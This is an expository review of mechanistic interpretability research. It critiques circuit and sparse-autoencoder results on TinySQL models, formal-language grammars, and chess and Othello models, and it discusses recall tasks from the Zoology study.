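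Each story comes with labels, because its prompt specified a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature, such as "Betrayal", "time travel", "noir" and "a twist ending". These labels might serve as hidden variables, but they are much less certain than the schema of a TinySQL example, because the model that wrote the stories may not have followed the prompt. When Finke and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to recover the labels from the finished stories, it got the topic right 49% of the time, the theme 22.5% and the style 14.5%. These rates are well above chance, given dozens of options, and the team regards them as a lower bound on the quality of the labels. A story also has no single correct next word, so a researcher can't score a circuit by exact match as in TinySQL.

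SimpleStories addresses defects in the older TinyStories data, in which 59% of the stories contain the phrase "once upon a time" and some contain stray characters. To see whether such quirks affect what models learn, Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each dataset and calculated from its weights how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. In the TinyStories model, the strongest of about 10 million connections led from the start of the text to "once", and stray characters accounted for roughly 6 to 10% of the unusually strong connections. In the SimpleStories model, nearly all of the strongest connections joined the pieces of split words. TinySQL's smallest base model was trained on TinyStories, so some of what researchers find in its weights may be left over from the stories and unrelated to SQL.

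## What circuit and feature methods find in TinySQL models of three sizes

TinySQL's generator supplies the correct query for every prompt, but nobody knows which circuit a TinySQL model uses to produce it. Harrasse and colleagues therefore tested the circuits they found in their fine-tuned models by comparing them with random circuits of similar size, and by comparing the circuits that two different methods produced. They mostly studied checkpoints trained on the synonym versions of the data, where a model can't always copy a name from the request.

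### From edge scores to a circuit

Harrasse and colleagues turned the scores from edge attribution patching (EAP) into a circuit as follows:

1. For each corrupted item, such as the table name in the schema, they ran EAP on the 15 batches of 100 prompt pairs and took the ten highest-scoring edges from each batch.
2. They discarded edges that didn't recur. At levels 1 and 2, an edge had to be in the top ten in all 15 batches. At level 3, 80% of the batches (12 of 15) were enough.
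3. They did this four times, covering every combination of exact names and synonyms for tables and fields.
4. They pooled the surviving edges for all items and listed the attention heads that these edges connect.
5. They ablated every other attention head and measured the recovered accuracy.

The consistency rule in step 2 removes edges that score highly only in some batches. An edge that reaches the top ten in 13 batches fails the test at level 2 but passes at level 3. The team relaxed the rule for level 3 because that level is more complex, so circuit sizes aren't strictly comparable across levels.

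The final test is much coarser than the edge scores. A head on the list keeps all its connections, including those with low scores, and every MLP runs normally. The resulting circuit is a set of heads that can do the task with the help of all the MLPs.

### Circuits in the smallest model

The smallest model has two layers of 16 heads. The table shows how many heads the procedure kept and how well the model did with only those heads, compared with the average for random circuits of similar size.

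| Checkpoint trained on | Tested on | Heads kept in layer 0 | Heads kept in layer 1 | Recovered accuracy | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 | 8 | 6 | 85.4% | 54.6% |
| Level 3 | Level 1 | 12 | 7 | 97.6% | 82.8% |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | 10 | 6 | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| Level 3 | Level 3 | 10 | 8 | 78.3% | 66.7% |

Every circuit does better than the average random one, so the edge scores do contain information about which heads matter. However, the circuits are not small, with between 44% and 59% of all heads. The circuit with the highest recovered accuracy, 97.6%, is also not the best evidence of localisation. It has 19 heads, and random circuits of about that size recover 82.8%, so choosing the heads with EAP adds 15 points, compared with 31 points for the level 1 checkpoint. The published baselines are averages without any measure of spread, so it is unclear how often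 a random choice does as well as EAP.

It is also unclear what the circuits were doing in these tests. The results tables label the test data "CS1", "CS2" and "CS3", which the paper uses elsewhere for the versions with exact field names. If the labels mean the same here, a circuit could score well by copying field names from the request, even in a checkpoint that had learned to handle synonyms.

### Larger models need whole layers

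The same procedure largely failed on the 0.5B and 1B models, where keeping only the selected heads recovered 5 to 10% accuracy. Harrasse and colleagues explain that many of the top edges in these models involved MLPs, so the procedure selected few heads.

The limit of ten edges per batch probably contributed. If each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, as is usual, the smallest model has about 1,000 edges, the 0.5B model about 180,000 and the 1B model about 390,000. Ten edges are about 1% of the total in the smallest model and less than 0.01% in the other two.

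To raise the accuracy, the team kept every head in a layer if EAP had selected any head there. In the 0.5B model, this kept 14 of 24 layers, or 196 of 336 heads, and recovered 71.6%. Random circuits of similar size recovered 30%, so the choice of layers mattered, though this doesn't explain much about what happens inside them.

In the 1B model, the circuit contains 14 of 16 layers and leaves out only the heads in layers 2 and 3. The paper gives no random baseline for it. The circuit hardly localises where the model looks up the table name, since it rules out at most two layers. Even those two may contribute, because accuracy without them is only 82%.

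Experiments on other models suggest that the problem is not limited to SQL. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. MLPs made up only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. The circuits were not specific to their tasks. With a variant of EAP, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. Harrasse and colleagues didn't run this kind of control, so the 14 layers they kept may be ones the model needs for almost any task. They could have checked this by ablating those layers and testing the model on a task unrelated to SQL.

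EAP's linear approximation may be another cause. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse its error for single components. If δ is the change in a component's activation and M is the output metric, the true effect of the change is

ΔM = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H contains the second derivatives of M. Attribution patching uses only the first term. If that term is 0.4 and the second is −0.3, the true effect is about 0.1, and a head that looked important is actually minor. The error came mainly from nonlinear steps later in the network, not from the altered component. Corrections based only on the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction at all.

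Zhang and Wang compute the second term with one additional backward pass. A version that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TinySQL's 0.5B model has up to 23 layers after a given head, whereas the smallest model has at most one, so the 0.5B model has much more room for such errors. But TinySQL used no such correction, so it is unknown how much of the failure one would have prevented.

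In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a close relative of TinySQL's middle base model, Venkatesh found that ablating one head was enough to make the model name the wrong recipient of an object, and ablating two destroyed most of its ability to continue a repeated sequence. These results are compatible with the large circuits found in the TinySQL models, because a model may fail without one particular head and still need 200 others. Ablating a head tests whether it is necessary, while ablating everything else tests whether the remaining heads are sufficient.

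### Zero ablation and mean ablation

When Harrasse and colleagues repeated their search with mean ablation, they found much smaller circuits. Four heads of the smallest model recovered 93.7% on level 1. For the level 3 checkpoint tested on level 2, head 11 in layer 0 alone recovered 99%. In the 0.5B model, the team examined one layer at a time. One head was enough in 14 of the 24 layers, and accuracy stayed near 98% in every layer with a published figure.

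The team still prefers zero ablation. Their mean-ablated circuits did about as well as random circuits of the same size, so the main results leave out the mean-ablated ones. They acknowledge that zero ablation makes circuits larger, and suggest that mean ablation may still be useful to researchers who want compact circuits and can accept less reliability.

Another possible explanation for this evidence is that a head's output hardly changes from one prompt to another, because all TinySQL prompts have the same layout. For example, if one number in a head's output averages 5 and varies between 4.9 and 5.1, mean ablation changes it by at most 0.1, while zero ablation changes it by about 5. If most heads behave like this, the averages supply nearly everything the model needs, and almost any small circuit passes the test. The test is harder to pass with zero ablation, but partly because zero ablation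 removes constant signals unrelated to the particular table or field. The comparison with random circuits therefore doesn't establish that zero ablation finds the heads that carry the names. Models whose circuit is known in advance allow a more direct comparison of mean and zero ablation.

The choice of ablation method strongly affects how small the circuits appear. On a conference poster, Harrasse and colleagues report that minimal circuits use 12 to 30% of a model's components. The low end of that range matches the four-head circuit found with mean ablation (4 of 32 heads is 12.5%), whereas the EAP circuits found with zero ablation in the smallest model have 14 to 19 heads.

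The 99% recovered accuracy is higher than the 97.6% exact-match accuracy of the checkpoint trained specifically on level 2. The paper doesn't define recovered accuracy precisely. It may be a share of the unablated model's accuracy, or the team may have used a more lenient scorer.

### Circuits from sparse autoencoders

For the second method, which starts from features, Harrasse and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on attention-head outputs and MLP activations, mainly in the smallest model. Each autoencoder had four times as many latents as its input had dimensions, and only the 16 largest latents could be active at once. The reconstructions explained more than 95% of the variance.

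The team then used the latents to choose heads and neurons:

1. They ranked the latents and tried keeping the top one, the top two, and so on, while ablating the rest.
2. They stopped when the model's output was similar enough to the original, or when adding latents no longer helped much.
3. They used the decoder weights of the chosen latents to estimate how much each head or neuron contributes.
4. They kept the largest contributors, up to a target share of the total. If four heads contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the target is 80%, the first two are enough, because they supply 8 of 10.

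Step 3 finds components that write strongly along the chosen directions, but these components may not affect the answer. The team later tested whether they do by zero-ablating everything outside the circuit, this time including MLP neurons.

| Model and training level | Tested on | Heads kept | Recovered accuracy | Share of model used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, level 1 | Level 1 | 9 | 80.6% | 42.7% |
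| Smallest, level 3 | Level 1 | 10 | 85.7% | 38.0% |
| Smallest, level 3 | Level 2 | 9 | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| Smallest, level 3 | Level 3 | 10 | 87.7% | 43.8% |
| Smallest, level 4 | Level 4 | 10 | 82.2% | 44.8% |
| Smallest, level 5 | Level 5 | 11 | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| 0.5B, level 1 | Level 1 | 251 | 88.1% | 69.9% |

On levels 2 and 3, these circuits recover more than the EAP circuits did, even though the level 3 circuit also leaves out the MLP neurons in layer 1. They keep fewer heads too, and all the heads listed for the smallest model are in layer 0. But most of the circuits include every MLP neuron in at least one layer, so the method often selected a whole MLP layer rather than specific neurons within it.

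For the 0.5B model, the paper presents the SAE circuit as finer-grained than the EAP circuit because it names individual heads. The SAE circuit does this in 16 of the 24 layers and keeps every head in the other eight, for a total of 251 of 336 heads, compared with 196 in the EAP circuit. The SAE circuit recovers more accuracy, but it is also larger, and the paper gives no random baseline for circuits of that size.

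The shares in the last column are rough at best. The level 5 circuit has the smallest share even though it has the most heads of any circuit in the smallest model and includes all MLP neurons in layer 0. Two circuits each have nine heads and a share of 42.7%, but one includes all MLP neurons in both layers and the other only those in layer 0. For the level 3 checkpoint tested on level 1, the main text gives 22.5% of components and 88.6% accuracy, but the paper's results tables give 38.0% and 85.7%. The text also mentions a version for the 0.5B model with 3.17% of its heads, or about 11, which can't be the 251-head circuit.

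Harrasse and colleagues call their circuits locally minimal, meaning that removing any component would lower accuracy. As evidence, they give the share of the model that each circuit uses. A low share would show that a circuit is small, but to show that it is minimal, they would have to remove its components one at a time and find that accuracy drops each time.

### Do the two methods agree?

Heads that both EAP and the SAE method select are more likely to matter, because the two methods work so differently. Harrasse and colleagues report that the overlap between the two methods is consistently higher than the overlap between EAP and random circuits, and take this as support for the SAE circuits. The second and third columns below give the published figures for layer 0, and the other columns come from counting heads in the published circuits. Two random sets of a and b heads, each drawn from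 the same 16, share a × b / 16 heads on average.

| Checkpoint and test | Overlap with SAE | Overlap with random | Heads in EAP and SAE circuits | Heads in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, tested on level 1 | 87.5% | 52.62% | 8 and 9 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Level 3, tested on level 1 | 70% | 74.85% | 12 and 10 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Level 3, tested on level 2 | 70% | 54.81% | 10 and 9 | 7 | 5.6 |
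| Level 3, tested on level 3 | 50% | 36.16% | 10 and 10 | 5 | 6.3 |

The second row contradicts the claim, since 70% is lower than the random baseline of 74.85%. The last row is also doubtful, because two random sets of ten heads out of 16 overlap by 62.5% on average, and the actual overlap is only 50%. The published baseline of 36.16% would fit random circuits of about six heads, not ten.

Only the first row looks like real agreement, because random sets of those sizes would share seven or more heads about 2% of the time. Over all four rows, the methods share 26 heads, compared with about 24 expected by chance. The published overlaps for layer 1 range from 50% to 62.5%, but they have no random baseline. They also can't be checked against the SAE circuits for the smallest model, which list no layer 1 heads.

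The methods also disagree about individual heads. EAP lists head 11 of layer 0 first in all four circuits, and that head recovered 99% by itself under mean ablation. Yet the SAE circuits for the level 3 checkpoint omit it and still recover 81 to 88%. In layer 1, the SAE analysis of table names ranks head 6 highest in the level 3 checkpoint, but none of the EAP circuits for that checkpoint includes it. The methods agree on head 1 of layer 0, which appears in every EAP circuit and which the SAE analysis ranks highest in that layer for table names.

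The methods may disagree because some heads are redundant. If either of two heads can pass on the table name, a circuit needs only one of them, and different methods may choose different ones. Harrasse and colleagues lean towards this view on their poster, where they report about 60% agreement and conclude that circuits are not uniquely identifiable. That conclusion fits the head counts better than the paper's claim of consistent overlap. Li and Subramani also found disagreement outside TinySQL. When they applied two attribution methods to the same task, the circuits shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either, while circuits that a single method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

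In the SAE analysis, nearly the same heads in the smallest model are important for table names and ORDER BY fields. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that either each head has several functions or the model uses one mechanism to pick out any part of the prompt it needs to copy. In layer 0, heads 1, 8 and 10 rank near the top in the checkpoints for all three levels. This may have little to do with SQL, because all three checkpoints began with the same pretrained weights.

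### Keywords before table names

The logit lens shows the layer at which a token becomes the model's top prediction. Harrasse and colleagues applied it to the larger models and examined three prompts closely in the 0.5B model. In those prompts, FROM first became the top prediction at layer 21 or 22 of 24, and MIN at layer 21. Table and field names reached the top only at layer 24.

In one example, the request was to count entries in the `orders` table. COUNT ranked 392nd after layer 1 and first after layer 16, then stayed first or second. The name "orders" ranked 7,664th after layer 21, 166th after layer 23, and first at the end. The team describes this as a two-phase process, in which the model first determines the query's intent and then connects it to the schema.

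In the detailed examples, keywords fairly clearly rank top before names do, but the paper's summary goes further than the data when it assigns intent to early layers and schema references to middle layers. The keywords first rank top only in the last third of the model, and the names only in the final layer. The keyword AS is an exception, first ranking top at layer 24 in both examples that contain it.

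The model may also have found the name before the layer where it ranks highly. A middle layer could already represent "orders" in directions that the unembedding doesn't map to that token, and a later layer could convert it into a prediction. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, consider the plain logit lens unreliable for this reason and use a version with a learned correction for each layer.

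Results from four general language models also suggest a simpler explanation for the two phases: keywords could appear first just because they are common and easy to predict. In those models, predictions from early layers were mostly very frequent tokens, which later layers usually replaced. Function words and punctuation settled earlier than nouns and verbs. Every TinySQL query contains FROM, whereas each table name is one of 200. COUNT is better evidence of intent because it depends on the request.

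An interchange intervention could separate these explanations. The researcher would run the model on a request about `orders`, replace the activations after layer 17 with those from an otherwise identical request about `links`, and check which table name the model outputs. If the answer changes to "links", the information was already present at layer 17, even though the logit lens didn't show it. Gupta and colleagues did something similar with multiple-choice questions. They inserted activations from a sentiment task and found that the model switched to answering "positive" or "negative" only when they inserted them in later layers, which matched their lens results.

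### Variation between similar prompts

All the circuits above are averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. Harrasse and colleagues also patched activations on individual prompts, and they print the results for four that each ask for the first field of a three-field table. The important components differed considerably even among these similar prompts, and the team reports the same variation throughout the suite.

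The consistency rule doesn't address this, because each of the 15 batches averages over 100 pairs drawn from the same templates. An edge can be in the top ten every time and still be unimportant for a large minority of prompts. The rule also discards unstable edges without recording how many there were, which would be a useful measure of the circuit's stability.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of circuits directly. They resampled the data 100 times and reran the whole circuit search each time. They also varied the wording of the prompts and the settings of the method. Their models included Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the base model for TinySQL's largest checkpoints. Even exact causal effects, which they computed for GPT-2 small, varied widely from one input to another. EAP and its variants added further noise,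 and small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits.

Some of the variation may depend on the form of the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a task about identifying who received an object, and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from one variant of a task often failed on another. TinySQL would suit the same experiment because its generator writes requests from 50 known templates. A researcher could extract one circuit per template and test it on the others.

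Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the method and the type of ablation, and that EAP works less well on larger models. They also note that even their best circuits recover only part of the accuracy, so important mechanisms may remain undetected. They did not run EAP on levels 4 and 5 because of the compute it required and the diminishing returns on harder tasks. The only circuits for filters and joins are therefore the SAE circuits in the smallest model, which cannot be compared with results from a second method.

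## Tasks whose hidden variables are known: formal languages, recall tasks and board games

Harrasse and colleagues could check a TinySQL circuit's output against the correct query, but they had little to check its inner workings against. Formal grammars and board games give researchers more to check against. A program that writes bracket strings can record how many brackets are open after each symbol, and a program that replays a chess game can list the piece on every square. The model sees only the symbols or the moves, so bracket depth and board position are hidden variables, and researchers can score a method on whether it finds them in the activations. A good score shows that the model contains the variable, but the model may still not use it. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) reports apparent examples of this.

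### How a grammar generates a string

Menon and colleagues generated their data with probabilistic context-free grammars (PCFGs). A PCFG has five parts:

- terminal symbols, which appear in finished strings
- nonterminal symbols, which are placeholders
- a start symbol, which is one of the nonterminals
- production rules, each of which replaces one nonterminal with a sequence of symbols
- a probability for each rule, with the probabilities for any one nonterminal adding up to 1

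"Context-free" means that a rule applies to its nonterminal regardless of the symbols around it. The simplest of the three grammars, Dyck-2, generates matched strings of round and square brackets:

S → S S | B₁ | B₂
B₁ → (S) |
B₂ → [S] | []

A derivation starts from S and replaces the leftmost nonterminal until none remains:

S ⇒ S S ⇒ B₁ S ⇒ (S) S ⇒ (B₂) S ⇒ ([]) S ⇒ ([]) B₁ ⇒ ([])()

Suppose S → S S has probability 0.2, the other two rules for S have probability 0.4 each, and every bracket rule has probability 0.5. This derivation then has probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0016. The depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0.

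| Language | Strings | Example | Hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | Matched brackets of two types | ([])() | The depth and the type of each open bracket |
| Expr | Arithmetic with each operator before its arguments | bin 4 un 7 | The number of expressions still missing |
| English | Simple subject-verb-object sentences | adjective, noun, verb, noun | The part of speech of each word |

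Operators in Expr take one, two or three arguments. A counter tracks how many expressions are still missing. It starts at 1, and a token that takes n arguments adds n − 1 to it. In "bin 4 un 7", the operator "bin" takes two arguments and "un" takes one, so the counter goes to 2, 1, 1 and then 0, which means the string is complete. The English grammar has six parts of speech with ten words each, and leaves out complications such as agreement and relative clauses.

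Menon and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each language. All three had two layers, four attention heads and a residual stream of 128 dimensions, and more than 99% of the strings they generated were valid.

### The effect of sparse autoencoder settings

The team then trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of each model's first layer. Some used a penalty on the sum of the latents (L1), and others kept only the k largest. They also tried four ways of normalising the data. To evaluate an SAE, they replaced the first layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model generate strings, and counted how many were valid. The table gives averages over dictionary sizes and sparsity strengths.

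| Language and sparsity method | No normalisation | Input and decoder normalised, with a learned offset | Input normalised | Input and reconstruction normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, L1 | 0.01% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Dyck-2, top-k | 49.27% | 3.48% | 50.02% | 0.06% |
| Expr, L1 | 33.31% | 6.50% | 0.06% | 0.49% |
| Expr, top-k | 99.88% | 69.14% | 99.76% | 0% |
| English, L1 | 0.29% | 1.13% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
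| English, top-k | 92.46% | 50.12% | 80.79% | 0.37% |

Top-k does better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and normalising the reconstruction leaves less than 1% of strings valid in every language, although Menon and colleagues see no clear trend in these numbers. The averages can also make L1 look worse than it is, because a few excessively strong penalties can hide a setting that works. One of the ten latents the team lists, which marks the last token of an Expr string, came from an L1 autoencoder, even though they write that L1 consistently failed to produce interpretable latents.

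*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same English grammar, offers a reason for some of this sensitivity. It argues that each type of SAE assumes concepts are arranged in a particular way in the activations. A latent in a standard SAE responds to everything on one side of a plane, so it can isolate adjectives only if a plane separates them from all other words. A top-k SAE uses the same number of latents for every concept, although some parts of speech occupy more dimensions than others. The paper's alternative, SpaDE, compares each activation with learned prototypes and activates the latents whose prototypes are nearest.

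They scored latents by F1, which combines precision P (how often the latent is right when active) with recall R (how many of the relevant words it catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1 for parts of speech, while two standard types of SAE scored lower. The follow-up confirms that the choice of SAE matters and links the failures to the geometry of the data. But F1 measures correlation, so these scores don't show whether changing a latent would change the output.

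### Latents that follow the grammar but have no effect

Menon and colleagues inspected latents by hand, guessed what each one represented, and measured the correlation between the latent's activation and the guess. They looked only at SAEs with good reconstruction. The correlations were high:

- In Expr, a latent active when exactly one expression was missing had a correlation of 0.972.
- In English, the latents for adjectives, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions had correlations between 0.932 and 0.999. The main text reports latents for every part of speech, but the detailed list has none for nouns or pronouns.
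- In Dyck-2, a latent for depths of 11 or more had a correlation of 0.924. Other latents took related values at the opening and closing brackets of a pair.

To test whether the model used these latents, the team clamped them, which means setting one latent to a fixed value, leaving the others alone, and continuing the model's run from the resulting reconstruction. They clamped the Expr latent to −v, 0 and v, where v is the largest absolute value it normally takes, and expected one extreme to make the model stop after a single expression. In the four published examples, the unfinished strings needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many under all three settings.

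For English, they clamped the adjective latent at 11 values from −v to v while the model generated text freely. The mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences hardly changed. Clamping the latents for other parts of speech had equally little effect. The team reports no clamping tests for Dyck-2.

### Why clamping might do nothing

Menon and colleagues conclude that these latents only correlate with the grammar. There are at least two other explanations.

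One possible explanation is that the Expr test was badly chosen. In a context-free grammar, the next token of an unfinished Expr string has the same probabilities whether one expression is missing or four. The count affects the next token only when it reaches zero and the string has to end. A latent for "exactly one missing" should therefore have little effect on the next-token prediction where it is active. Clamping it to zero also changes nothing where it is already zero.

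The adjective test is stronger because an adjective in this grammar must be followed by a noun. Redundancy is a more likely explanation here. Every word belongs to one part of speech, so any latent that identifies the word also identifies its part of speech. The SAE with the adjective latent kept 128 latents active at a time, as many as the activation has dimensions. If a researcher changes one, the next layer can probably still detect from the other 127 that the word is an adjective.

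An interchange intervention could help distinguish redundancy from correlation. The researcher would replace the activation at an adjective with one from a verb, first in full and then only in the adjective and verb latents. If the full swap changes which words come next and the partial one doesn't, the rest of the activation carries enough information by itself. The researcher could then remove that information and clamp the latent again.

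Research on larger models has found that only some latents affect the output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied latents that respond to a single word, for which the expected effect is obvious. Ablating them significantly lowered the model's logit for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But the effects were often small. Only 13% of the latents for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of those for numbers.

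The results also depended on which set of SAEs was used. With the publicly available LlamaScope set, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96 to 98% of cases, which Cho and colleagues interpret as redundancy. Latents from two other sets were harder to replace. A null result like the one for adjectives may therefore reflect the SAEs as much as the model.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) separates latents into three groups: those with large effects, those that are selective but have no effect, and those whose effects go in the right direction but are small because many other latents carry the same information. It attributes the large effects to information the model has not stored redundantly. In its experiments, the most selective latents did not have the largest effects, so ranking latents by correlation is a poor way to find those that do.

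*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses correlation only as a first filter. It looks for latents whose activations barely overlap between singular and plural nouns, then tests which of them affect the form of a later verb. One latent that passed both steps responds to plural nouns for living things and partly causes the model to use plural verbs.

### Training latents to have an effect

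Menon and colleagues proposed to reward causal effects during SAE training. Let g(l) be the model's output logits when it continues from the latents l. For a token with latents l₁, the method finds the token in the same string whose latents l₂ are most similar, and draws a random λ between 0 and 1. It then adds this term to the loss:

L_causal = mean squared difference between g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

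The term is small when mixing the latents mixes the outputs in the same proportion. For example, if l₁ gives a noun a logit of 4 and l₂ gives it 0, an equal mixture should give 2. If the mixture gives 3.5, the squared error is 2.25.

SAEs trained this way on English had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and clamping them now had the predicted effects. Higher values of an adjective latent produced more nouns, and higher values of the verb latents produced fewer verbs. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of words shifted, so the latents gave only crude control. Since clamping can reveal an effect in this model, the method is less likely to explain the earlier null result on adjectives.

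On Dyck-2 and Expr, SAEs trained with the causal loss had no interpretable latents. Menon and colleagues suggest that the loss rewards latents with a nearly linear effect on the output. Such latents would act through the second layer's MLP, while matching brackets and counting expressions require attention, which is much less linear.

Their test of this explanation gave mixed results. They clamped an adjective latent and measured which changes inside the second layer reproduced the effect, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Changing only the MLP's output brought the model close to its clamped run (a divergence of 0.0065), and changing only the attention output left it close to its normal run (0.00009). Both results fit the explanation.

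The team then split the MLP's input into the part that comes directly from the SAE and the part that comes through attention. They expected the direct part to matter. According to their table, changing the direct part left the output near normal (0.0048), while changing the attention part brought it close to the clamped run (0.04). They write that the results are as expected, but these two results are the opposite. Either two rows of the table are swapped, or the latent acts through attention.

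### Board positions as a standard for sparse autoencoders

Menon and colleagues chose by hand which latents to examine. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, scored whole SAEs automatically using board games. They used two existing transformers, each with 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. One was trained on 20 million random legal games of Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. The other was trained on 16 million human chess games. Both models received only lists of moves.

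The team trained over 500 SAEs per game on the activations after the sixth layer, and introduced two scores:

- Coverage takes each property of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and finds the latent with the best F1 for it. The score is the average of these F1 values. Chess has 64 × 12 = 768 such properties and Othello has 64 × 2 = 128.
- Board reconstruction first finds latents that are right about some square at least 95% of the time. It then rebuilds new positions from whichever of these latents are active, and measures the F1 of the rebuilt boards.

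A latent can contribute much more to board reconstruction than to coverage. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 320 positions, and a latent is active in 96 of those and in 4 others. Its precision is 0.96 and its recall 0.30, so it adds only 0.46 to the coverage average. But it is reliable enough for board reconstruction, and other latents can detect the knight in the remaining positions. Many latents responded to particular combinations of pieces.

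| Score | Best SAE, model with random weights | Best SAE, trained model | Linear probe, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property from the activations. Its near-perfect scores show that the information is present and that the SAEs miss some of it. The scores on random weights show that the SAEs mostly pick up what the models have learned. An appendix table in the same paper lists lower scores for the best chess SAE (0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction) without explaining the difference.

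The comparison with random weights is even more important for chess strategy, as these coverage scores show:

| Property | Linear probe, trained model | SAE, trained model | SAE, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
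| The player can fork major pieces | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The score of 0.54 for "can give check" is barely above the score for random weights. When a property is common, a latent that is always active can get a fairly high F1. If a player could give check in 35% of positions, such a latent would have a precision of 0.35, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.52. The queen score has a different problem, because a queen is usually still on the board early in the game, and an untrained model's activations already encode the move number.

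Karvonen and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by ignoring pieces on their starting squares. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which contains little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

SAEs with 8,192 latents also did better on the two scores than those with 4,096, although they looked equally good on older measures, namely the number of active latents and how well the model worked with their reconstructions. But the researchers chose the list of properties, so a low score may mean that the model represents the game using ones not on the list. Planting known features directly in artificial activations avoids this uncertainty.

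### How the board-game scores held up

Later researchers had mixed success in using these scores to rank SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared a new design with four older ones on the chess model and found that their best results were fairly similar on both scores. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found much larger differences on Othello, with reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938 across eight designs. However, they chose SAEs with about the same number of active latents, around 220, instead of comparing each design at its best. Their scores may therefore reflect how well each design works at that sparsity more than which design is best overall.

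Cao and colleagues also found that the code for the Othello coverage score divides by 192 properties, including 64 for empty squares, but leaves out the empty squares when it computes the F1 values. Even a perfect SAE therefore can't score above 128/192 = 0.667. If the published 0.52 has the same divisor, the average F1 over the other 128 properties was about 0.78, and the SAEs were considerably closer to the linear probe's 0.99 than they appear in the table.

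Neither score tests whether the model uses the latents. For Othello, Cao and colleagues describe separate evidence that it does, from several studies in which editing the model's representation of the board changed its next move. They also describe a warning from Vafa and others about a version trained on championship games instead of random ones. That version treated identical boards differently depending on the moves that had led to them, and it wrote mostly invalid games after a few of its moves were swapped for other legal ones. Cao and colleagues infer that a model can predict legal moves and encode the board almost perfectly while probably relying on memorised patterns of moves.

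In their own experiments on the rules of the game, they found that the random-game model's activations change less than usual from one move to the next when a move is illegal. They scored how well this separates legal from illegal moves, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. The score was about 0.68 for the raw activations and 0.75 for the latents of the best SAE. This is a modest practical use for an SAE, but they leave it to future work to test whether changing the activations would cause an illegal move.

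### Recall tasks and what their designers missed

In a recall task, the hidden variable is the pairing of keys with values. The model reads a sequence such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" and has to answer 3, the value that followed C earlier. Designers of new architectures often use such tasks to test alternatives to attention, which compares every token with every earlier one and so needs compute that grows with the square of the text's length. Alternatives that need less compute include state space models, which carry a fixed-size summary along the text, and gated convolutions, which mix earlier tokens using learned weights that depend on distance.

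Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Zoology* that recall also matters in ordinary text. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the gated-convolution models predicted text worse than the attention models. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that completed a word pair seen earlier in the same text, although these made up 6.4% of all tokens. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a gated-convolution model 20 times its size.

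This surprised the *Zoology* team, because earlier convolution models had solved synthetic recall tasks perfectly. Each sequence in those tasks contained only one question, always at the same position, and the tasks used fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, with a large vocabulary. The team therefore designed a version with several questions per sequence, which reproduced the gap that the older tasks had failed to detect.

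### Similar accuracy from different mechanisms

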